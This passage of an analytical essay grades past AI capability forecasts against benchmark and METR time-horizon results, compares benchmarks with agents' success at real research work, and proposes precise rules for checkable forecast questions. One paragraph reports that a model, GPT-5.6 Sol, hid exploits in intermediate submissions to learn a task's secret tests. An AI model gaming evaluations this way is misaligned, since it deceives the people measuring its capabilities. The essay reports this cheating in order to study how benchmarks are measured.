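The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in about six months, compared with about two months in the scenario.

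Progress on METR's 80% horizon ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. A grade for the published forecast should use 0.66, since readers saw the faulty curve, but 1.04 is the better test of the underlying model.

The overall grade also depends on how the authors averaged the scores. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction scores 84%. The authors prefer to average by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute, and those would otherwise dominate the result. That is a sensible reason, but they chose the method after they knew the outcomes.

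The speedup that AI gives to AI research pulls the average down, because it came out at only 17% of the predicted pace. According to a reply from the AI 2027 side on Second Thoughts, this is mostly because the forecasters lowered their estimate of the speedup that already existed in early 2025, so part of the apparent delay is a correction to the starting point.

In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again and got roughly 70 to 90%. This time it left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench one that had missed badly, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show that reality had caught up with the scenario.

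By then, the group was also using a newer model, which forecasts how much AI speeds up AI research. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, had put the probability of a speedup that large by November at under 4%.

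Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

This outcome is the least certain in the record, because nobody measured the 1.7-fold speedup from AI directly. It combines two METR estimates, that the pace roughly doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the increase. At the low end of METR's range, a 1.3-fold acceleration, the speedup from AI would be only 1.24, well within what Greenblatt expected. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless treat the result as a failure of their model and have begun looking for the cause.

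### The record so far

The table includes forecasts whose date has passed and forecasts for the end of 2026 that models have already passed or nearly reached.

| Made | Forecast by | Quantity and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From December 2024 | AI Digest survey, median | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| From December 2024 | AI Digest survey, median | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
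| From December 2024 | AI Digest survey, median | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| From December 2024 | AI Digest survey, median | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| From December 2024 | AI Digest survey, median | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| February 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues, extrapolation | SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| February 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues, extrapolation | Cybench, January 2026 | 66% | 82% |
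| February 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues, extrapolation | RE-Bench, January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*, scenario | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*, scenario | All graded quantities, 2025 | pace of 100% | about 65% |
| September 2025 | Schrittwieser, extrapolation | Eight hours of work | by mid-2026 | February 2026, at 50% success |
| January 2026 | Cotra, trend and judgment | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | reportedly about 40 hours already |
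| January 2026 | Cotra, extrapolation | ECI, end of 2026 | 169 | 167 in September |
| February 2026 | Manifold, market | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 20 hours | reportedly about 40 hours already |
| Spring 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| August 2026 | AI Futures model, Kokotajlo's settings | Speedup from AI of at least 1.7, November 2026 | under 4% likely | about 1.7, inferred |

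### Did extrapolation beat expert judgment?

The survey and the two-step method covered three of the same benchmarks at almost the same date. They were nearly tied on SWE-bench Verified, at 88% and 87%. The two-step method was slightly closer on Cybench, at 66% to the survey's 62%, but the survey was far closer on RE-Bench. Many survey participants knew about o3 and could allow for reasoning models, while the two-step method relied mostly on data from older models.

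Extrapolating from a recent slope would have predicted time horizons better than Cotra, the traders and the expert panel did. Their figures were all close to METR's slowest trend. A 131-day doubling time would have given 40 hours instead of 20 or 24 for the 50% horizon, and 5.8 hours instead of 3.4 for the 80% horizon.

Judgment also failed by forecasting too much progress. To keep up with *AI 2027*, the 80% horizon would have to reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026, which is about 35 times the expert panel's forecast of 3.4 hours for the same date. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in April, it would be about 13 hours at the end of December, roughly four times the experts' forecast and a ninth of the scenario's.

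A plain trend line is a good default, and forecasters who departed from it mostly did worse. The exception is when a new kind of model has just appeared and is barely represented in the data. In early 2025, o3 was a good reason to depart from the trend in older scores, although many participants moved their FrontierMath forecasts a little too far.

### Direction of the errors

Among benchmarks scored in percent, all three forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, while both forecasts for Cybench and the one for OSWorld were too low. These errors partly cancel when averaged, as Owen's result would lead us to expect. The survey's forecasts for its four percentage benchmarks missed by 10 points on average, but a forecast of the aggregate would have missed by only 6.5 points, because the four forecasts average 62.5% and the four results 69%. Cotra's accurate forecast was also for an aggregate,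 the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Forecasts of time horizons from September 2025 on were nearly all too low. Forecasters had too little confidence that the faster growth since 2024 would last. Cotra was too optimistic about most benchmarks for 2025 and too cautious about time horizons a year later, which is a reason to be wary of correcting for the previous year's mistakes.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar error about the gap between kinds of tasks. Its author had expected 50% horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check as on METR's suite, but he now estimates they are about 20 times as long. Naam's objection concerns the opposite error, that trend forecasts overshoot on real research tasks.

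### How errors grew with lead time

A forecaster in late February 2025, just after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could have fitted a line to METR's record-setting models since 2023 or only to those since 2024. The table below compares both lines with the six record-setters that followed, using the horizons that Donahue lists. A positive number means the model's horizon was longer than the line predicted, and each unit is a factor of two.

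| Model | Days ahead | Line from 2023, error in doublings | Line from 2024, error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 164 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 267 | +1.1 | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | +1.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 290 | +1.7 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | +2.4 | −0.1 |

The line from 2023, which doubles every 189 days, was too low every time. For February 2026 it gave 2.3 hours, less than a fifth of Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The line from 2024, which doubles every 95 days, gave 12.7 hours. Its errors didn't grow steadily with time, because its slope was about right and the remaining error was mostly scatter among individual models.

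The standard formula for prediction intervals would have understated the error in the forecast based on the longer history. Five of the six models fall outside the 80% intervals around the line from 2023, compared with one for the line from 2024. The intervals from 2024 are also narrower, although they are based on one fewer model.

This backtest makes the steep line look more accurate than it would have in a real forecast, because it uses horizons from METR's enlarged suite, including corrections that nobody had in early 2025. It also covers only one period, in which the recent slope happened to last. If growth had fallen back to its older pace in mid-2025, the trend fitted to the longer history would have been more accurate. The backtest still gives some reason to lean toward the recent slope, and so toward the upper half of the 43 to 420 hour range for mid-2027.

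At leads of five to ten months, the errors of the two trend lines range from almost zero to 1.7 doublings, a factor of 3.2. The forecast for 30 June 2027 is harder than it looks from December 2026 because it starts from Opus 4.6, which makes its lead 510 days, 50% longer than the longest in the table.

The other forecasts provide less evidence about how error changes with lead time. Progress at 65% of the forecast pace implies a delay that grows in proportion to lead time, to about two months after half a year and four months after a year. But Cotra's horizon forecast already looked too low after 22 days, when a single new model covered more than half the distance to her year-end median.

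### Which forecasts get checked

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study drafted largely by language models, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The 16 rows in the table above provide fewer than 16 independent tests because several share an outcome. Three depend on SWE-bench Verified, and two on the same unconfirmed horizon of about 40 hours.

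A forecast for the end of 2026 is proven too low as soon as a model passes it, but it can't be proven too high until the date arrives. Anyone searching in December 2026 for forecasts already proven wrong will therefore find mostly ones that were too low. This bias affects Cotra's horizon forecast, the Manifold market and the expert panel, and it exaggerates the impression that forecasters always expect too little progress.

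People also choose which of their forecasts to revisit, and they have more reason to revisit the ones that came true. Cotra and the AI Futures Project published their misses along with their hits, which makes their records more useful than most. But both graded their own work, and the AI Futures Project had to choose among averages that ranged from 58% to 84%.

The AI Digest survey is the fairest sample here because its organizers wrote the questions in advance and published a result for every benchmark. Its forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. They were made about a year ahead, and their errors on the four percentage benchmarks ranged from less than one percentage point to 20.

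## Would a correct benchmark forecast tell us what models can do at work?

Suppose METR measures a 50% horizon of 180 hours in June 2027, as one of the straight lines predicts. A manager who then expects the model to take over a month-long project is also assuming that success on METR's tasks carries over to the company's own projects. We can't test that assumption with the trend line, because all its points come from METR's tasks.

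### How benchmark tasks differ from jobs

Lee points out that benchmark tasks are mostly well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In a workplace, one task often depends on another, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well. Marcus adds that a software engineer may oversee projects for months or years, whereas METR's tasks take a day or two at most.

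When Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon, they named five differences between their tasks and real work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgments. The model never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks involve a scarce resource, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it.

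In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that these differences undermine the chart. METR had rated its tasks on 16 "messiness factors", and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The 30% figure covers models only up to early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what models can do now. Kwa and colleagues also saw no obvious sign that models were improving more slowly on the messier tasks. If that is still true, models do worse on messy tasks but improve on them at a similar rate.

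Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. He checked 35 of the 46 task families that supply most of METR's original tasks longer than a minute. Eleven have public solutions, and another ten have public tasks. *How to game the METR plot* adds that METR's published task descriptions would let a company buy or generate training data for very similar problems. A model trained that way could score higher on METR's chart while improving very little at anything else.

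A bonus for speed weakens one part of his criticism of the human times. METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, and that would make the tasks look longer than they are. But the fastest person on each task also earned a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average completion time. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone earning $100 an hour gains $100 by working an extra hour but risks a $400 bonus. The extra hour is worth it only if it lowers their chance of winning the bonus by less than 25 percentage points.

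The human sample was small, with about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people from the professional networks of METR's staff. This makes the height of the trend line uncertain, although ErnestScribbler's rerun suggests that errors in the human times have little effect on its slope.

Time horizons also vary between fields. In a January 2026 note, METR reported that they are fairly similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate. If price reflects the hours a job takes, longer jobs were no harder for the model, and a time horizon would mean little there.

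### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing how often coding agents succeed at the work that members of its research organization give them. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed (*Research acceleration*, September 2026 edition). The users include people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

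OpenAI counts only tasks whose outcome it can establish. This probably excludes some of the messiest work, where success is hardest to judge, so the true success rate may be lower. In the September data, over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Because OpenAI updated its method, a forecaster shouldn't combine the September and November series.

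AI success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same report that appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some categories may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
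| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts such data into 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward because some assignments may have been ambiguous or impossible and some failures may have come from faulty tools.

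Naam compares these horizons with estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which are 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times as long for Google (roughly six hours). He finds that the original *AI 2027* forecast overstates real task lengths more than 100-fold. He also reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have under either the scenario or METR's trend.

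*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its own model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work are becoming automated with people still involved.

### How much of the gap is real?

Part of Naam's gap arises because his benchmark figures of six and nine hours are projected from an index rather than measured. In the spring, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 21 times Google's 9 minutes. Models had probably improved by October, so the true gap for OpenAI may be between 12 and 33 times.

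The human times also differ. METR times skilled professionals, but a specialist may be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long its own experts would need, a task it rates at 16 minutes could take up to 160 minutes on METR's scale. Naam correctly replies that his gaps are larger than tenfold, but a tenfold correction would leave a factor of only about three or four to explain.

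An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of assignments fail because the instructions are unclear or a tool breaks, and the rest follow METR's curve with β = 1. The 50% horizon falls by 30%, but the 80% horizon falls by 75%. If 20% of assignments fail this way, no task is short enough for 80% success. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, and he says uncertainty about its size doesn't change his conclusions.

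OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check on the growth rate. The table uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups and fits METR's formula to them, without adjusting for hopeless assignments.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 1.0 | 0.66 | none |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 154 days |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 580 days |

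The agents' time horizon at 80% success hardly grew, which agrees with Naam. At 50% success, it doubled every 154 days, not much slower than the 131 days METR found for models since 2023. The two results differ because agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the fitted curve and kept the 80% horizon short.

The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because both groups of tasks are far longer than 16 minutes. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the calculation would give an 80% horizon of 28 minutes. A lower success rate on long tasks makes the curve steeper, which raises the estimate for short ones. The 50% horizon would barely change. OpenAI's data on shorter tasks can give a better estimate of the 80% horizon than this calculation, but Naam's claim that performance at work is falling ever further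 behind the benchmarks still depends on the success level he chose.

The choice of tasks adds further uncertainty. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If a team splits its assignments equally between monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and writing code for serving models, where they succeed 25% of the time, the overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring rises to 70% of the assignments, the overall rate rises to 63%, even though the agents are no better.

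The bias can also go the other way. Researchers who trust a new model may give it harder work, and someone who keeps raising the difficulty until half the attempts fail will always see a 50% success rate. METR also selects for difficulty, since it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. A benchmark horizon can therefore be too short for ordinary work of the same length, which would make Naam's gap too small.

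### Compared with whom?

Naam's comparison doesn't include a human success rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people, like models, fail more often on longer tasks. A curve fitted to METR's human attempts gives people a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks and about 3% on month-long tasks. GPT-5 was more reliable than these people on tasks of up to 4.5 hours, almost twice its 50% horizon. According to the post, METR's task lengths also understate how long an average engineer would take, because they are based only on successful attempts.

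By this human-relative measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. However, METR considers its human success rates a weak standard because people had little incentive to finish long tasks. An employee can't usually abandon a month-long project after a day, so these rates probably understate what people achieve at work.

OpenAI's researchers find their agents useful despite the short 80% horizon. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. At busy times, two-thirds ran four or more agents at once. In another survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months to keep the agents. These are answers to hypothetical questions, but they show why success without help is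 an incomplete measure of usefulness, because a researcher can correct an agent halfway through, discard a failed attempt, or run several attempts in parallel.

The same researchers also say agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review, weaknesses that a pass mark can miss. TechRadar notes that finished-looking work can contain errors that take people a long time to correct. Researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

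### Twice as long is not twice as capable

A model with twice the time horizon of another isn't necessarily twice as capable. Opus 4.6's horizon of 719 minutes is 367 minutes longer than GPT-5.2's, a bigger increase than all the progress from zero to GPT-5.2. But the same increase is only about one doubling, compared with six and a half doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Both calculations are correct, and we can't tell from the data which one measures capability.

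The Epoch index is more dependable for ranking models than for measuring how much better one is than another. Another S-shaped formula could fit the scores about as well as the logistic one but space the models differently. The spacing also depends partly on which tests exist, because benchmark developers design new ones to separate current models.

Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, is an even clearer example. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a choice among eight equally likely options. In November 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity of its models before the later stages of training and proposed it as a common measure for the industry. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity. Over the same period, the time horizon grew from 4 minutes to 352. He concludes that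 nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. The website for his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the objection in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*. The article accepts that a line that has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two. But you can't tell from the height of a line what a model can do. For example, nobody could have worked out from perplexity alone how well a model would play chess.

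This objection is strongest for abilities that no model has shown yet. It is weaker for ordinary work, because a company can try today's models and compare the results with the models' benchmark scores. Time horizons are also easier to interpret than perplexity, since they at least give a success rate on a known kind of task. But a forecaster lacks a way to convert success on those tasks into success on the work in question, and OpenAI's figures suggest that the conversion differs even between jobs in one research organization.

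### From a benchmark forecast to a forecast about work

With β = 1, a 50% horizon of 180 hours in mid-2027 would mean 98% success on METR tasks of 2.8 hours. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of about that length.

A forecast about work should therefore extrapolate from success rates measured at work. From March to October, agents' odds of success at OpenAI grew by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones. At the same pace, agents would succeed on about 75% of the shorter tasks and 72% of the longer ones by 30 June 2027. These are much better guesses about OpenAI's research than 98%, but they are based on measurements from only two dates. If both trends continued, agents would do better on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones from about December 2027. That is implausible, so at least one of the trends must change.

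Such a series needs a fixed mix of tasks, or at least separate results for each kind of work. It should also include how often people intervene and how often a competent colleague succeeds with the same instructions.

Whether an agent saves time at work depends on how long its output takes to check as well as how often it succeeds. Suppose a person needs 60 minutes to do a task and 15 minutes to check an agent's attempt, and redoes the task whenever the agent fails. If setting the agent to work takes no time, using it saves time on average when it succeeds more than 25% of the time. If checking takes 40 minutes, the agent must succeed more than two-thirds of the time. The same model could therefore save time at one company but not at another, even on tasks of the same length.

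METR has tried to express such costs as a single number. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. People spend an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that don't work.

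The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which would pay a person for 22 hours at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The contest is closer to a real research project than most benchmark tasks, and the measure includes both computing and labor costs. But the contest is still scored by time, and many jobs can't be scored that way.

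## What must a forecast state so that it can be checked?

Decision analysts test a question about the future by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without first asking what it means. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975), an early account of this method from Stanford Research Institute, describes how to turn an expert's judgment into probabilities. The version reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) includes the clairvoyant test.

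Ronald Howard renamed it the clarity test, and *Decision Analysis* (1988) says it "makes sure we know what we are talking about". The test imagines a clairvoyant who has access to all future newspapers and instrument readings. In later teaching, Howard added that the clairvoyant has no judgment. The clairvoyant could read the number on METR's website in July 2027 but couldn't judge whether a model had "really" done a week's work.

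The psychologist Philip Tetlock applies the same test to forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions and organizers score the answers. In *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015), he explains that a question passes if it leaves little room for debate afterwards about who was right.

A forecast can give a date and a price and still be hard to check. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet that by the end of 2021 a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100. When the date came, it was unclear what "restaurant", "regularly" and "sell" meant, and an arbiter had to settle the bet. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to reassess their plans when they see concrete, observable signs, such as AI systems showing they can independently complete software projects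 that last several weeks. Even someone who could see the future would have to ask how often the systems must succeed, on which projects and according to whom.

### What a benchmark forecast must fix

A forecast that a model will reach a one-week horizon must state how many hours it counts as a week and which success rate it uses. A week may mean 40 working hours or 168 clock hours. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours could have an 80% horizon of only 10 hours. Raising the 80% horizon to 40 hours would take two more doublings, or about 260 days at 131 days per doubling.

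A forecast must state which version of the benchmark it refers to. Costa concludes that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a measuring system. For example, a forecast of "METR's time horizon" made in October 2026 could refer to the January tasks or to the ones that replaced them in November.

A forecast must state **the harness and the budget**. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 37 points apart, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that rival developers can't use the software behind the higher one. Smaller differences are easier to miss. In November 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work that gives partial credit. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the two models ran at different reasoning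 settings. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. If Fable had averaged 60% on the 113 tasks, its score on all 122 would be 56% with no credit for the other nine and 63% with full credit.

A forecast must state **which models count**. A company may sell a model to anyone, offer it to selected customers or keep it in-house, and its best in-house model may be well ahead of its public ones. The same model can also exist in several versions. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of the safeguards.

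A forecast for 30 June must say which event has to happen by then. METR often tests models before release, so a model could pass a threshold in a test in June, go on sale in July and appear on METR's chart in August. A firm date also prevents forecasters from excusing a miss by saying that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) observes that forecasters tend to say this when their forecasts look wrong.

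The forecast should name the organization whose published score will be used to check it, because companies and outside evaluators often get different scores for the same model. Costa also cites research in which the same answers received different scores when a different language model judged them. Outside evaluators aren't always free to publish what they like. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's summary on Sol, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary that METR (2026) wrote on Claude Opus 5.5.

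A forecast must state **how to score runs that break the rules** and whose classification of those runs counts. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol, for instance, hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness, which is why its estimates of Sol's horizon ranged widely. METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat.

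A forecast must state how the question resolves if the benchmark ends or no figure appears. METR's capability tests of Opus 5.5 ran for ten business days and used five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. A speedrun result can't settle a question about time horizons. The obvious fallback rules are to void the question or to count a missing figure as a no, but both can distort the answer.

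Suppose there is a 50% chance that the best model's horizon exceeds a threshold. Suppose also that METR has a 60% chance of publishing a figure if the horizon exceeds the threshold and a 90% chance if it doesn't, because very long horizons are harder to measure. A forecaster who knows this should give different probabilities depending on how the forecast will be scored if METR publishes no figure.

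| Rule if METR publishes no figure | Correct probability of yes |
|---|---|
| Void the question | 40% |
| Count it as a no | 30% |
| Let a perfectly informed panel decide | 50% |

A question decided by a panel's vote can pass the clairvoyance test even though real panels make mistakes, because the clairvoyant only has to read the result of the vote. Tetlock mentions a similar proposal by Drazen Prelec of MIT to have forecasters predict what a panel of experts will conclude. According to *Systematizing epistemics*, the author of a question can either write out every detail in advance or state the intention and set up a procedure for deciding details later. For a benchmark that may change several times before mid-2027, it works best to set fixed rules for the likely cases and leave the rest to a panel.

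A forecast must state **a probability or a full distribution**. Tetlock and colleagues report that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on the context. For a number such as an index score, a median and a few percentiles are more informative than a probability for a single threshold. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein found that people tend to start from a familiar value and adjust it too little, so their interviewers asked for extreme values first, then for scenarios that could produce even more extreme results, and only later for the middle of the range.

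Experts often assume, without saying so, that there will be no war, strike or new regulation, and they don't feel responsible for the miss when such an event happens. A trend forecast usually rests on the unstated assumption that the leading developers will keep working at their present pace. The forecaster can make the forecast conditional on that assumption or include the chance that it fails, but must say which. A conditional forecast must also define its condition, such as a halt of at least 90 days in all training runs above a stated size at three named companies.

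### Rewriting "by mid-2027 AI will do week-long tasks"

This claim may already be true at a 50% success rate, since GPT-6 Astra reportedly completes tasks about a work week long. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to questions about AI, lists badly chosen parameters as a common mistake, and a threshold that models have already passed is a badly chosen parameter. Requiring 80% success reopens the question and is closer to what most people mean by "do".

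| Clause added | Readings it excludes |
|---|---|
| An 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours | a model that runs for a week, a single lucky success, success half the time, a week of 168 hours |
| on METR's task suite of 20 November 2026 | other tests of long tasks, METR's older suites |
| with the harness and token budget METR chooses | a company's demonstration with special software or unlimited attempts |
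| for a model that any paying customer in the United States can use | internal models, previews for selected partners |
| by 30 June 2027, with publication by 30 September | models that go on sale in August, results that appear in 2028 |
| according to METR's point estimate | company claims, recalculations by outsiders, the upper end of an interval |
| with cheating runs counted as failures | a higher figure that includes exploits |
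| with a panel if there is no usable figure | "METR just hasn't measured it yet" |
| with a probability of 38% | "will" in the sense of anything from likely to certain |
| whether or not developers pause | "it would have happened without the pause" |

The publication deadline leaves METR 92 days after the last eligible release, more than the 77 days it took to add Gemini 3 Pro. The complete question reads:

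> Will METR publish an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours for a model that any paying customer in the United States could use by 30 June 2027? The answer is yes if the highest point estimate for such a model on METR's website at the end of 30 September 2027 (UTC) is at least 40 hours. The estimate must come from the task suite of 20 November 2026, or from the new suite if METR has replaced it, with the harness and token budget METR chose. If METR gives several figures for a model, the question uses the one that counts cheating runs as failures. If METR's highest figure is only a lower bound, the answer is yes if that bound is at least 40 hours. If the bound is below 40 hours, or if METR has published no horizon for any model released in 2027, three researchers named in advance decide by majority vote, by 31 October, whether an eligible model reached 40 hours. The question still stands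 if development pauses.

The 38% comes from a rough calculation. Doubling every 131 days from Claude Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in April 2026, the 80% horizon reaches about 33 hours by the end of June 2027, slightly below the threshold. If the uncertainty is 1.29 doublings, as in the combined range for the 50% horizon, the chance of reaching 40 hours is 42%. A three-month pause by all leading developers would lower the central estimate to about 21 hours and the chance to 23%. With a 20% chance of such a pause, the overall probability is

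0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 23% = 38%.

This ignores any difference between METR's January and November tasks, which could easily matter more than the pause.

Publishing all three inputs lets readers replace the 20% with their own estimate. It also gives decision-makers more conditional information. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions because a government can't tell from a bare probability whether any of its choices would change the outcome. However, a conditional forecast doesn't necessarily show cause and effect. For example, companies might pause because a new model turned out to be alarmingly capable. Long horizons would then be more common in the cases with a pause than in those without one, even though the pause itself slowed progress.

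### A question on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The index is a number with no natural threshold, so it suits a full distribution.

> What will be the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index among models that any paying customer in the United States could use by 30 June 2027? The answer is the point estimate on Epoch AI's website at the end of 31 July 2027 (UTC), however wide its interval. If Epoch AI has changed the scale, the score is converted linearly to the scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If Epoch AI has not updated the index since 1 June 2027, the question is void.

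A forecaster might answer with a median of 177, a 10% chance of less than 172 and a 10% chance of more than 184. The median is the value of Epoch AI's fitted line. The index would be at roughly 172 if growth had fallen back to 6 points a year at the end of November 2026, and at 184 if the public frontier had improved at 1.9 times its old rate since then.

The conversion rule works because those two models define the published scale. Suppose Epoch AI moves to a new scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 300, GPT-5 scores 400 and the best model scores 535. The best model is 2.35 times as far above Sonnet as GPT-5 is. On the old scale, that distance is 2.35 × 20, or 47 points, which added to Sonnet's 130 gives 177. The rule can't undo a refit that changes the spacing between models, and the forecaster must accept that risk.

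### A question on a percentage score

GDPx is a benchmark of long professional tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and cybersecurity. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark was introduced on 2 November (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026). Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 12%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. Each task has an eight-hour limit, and the models work in their own companies' coding tools where possible.

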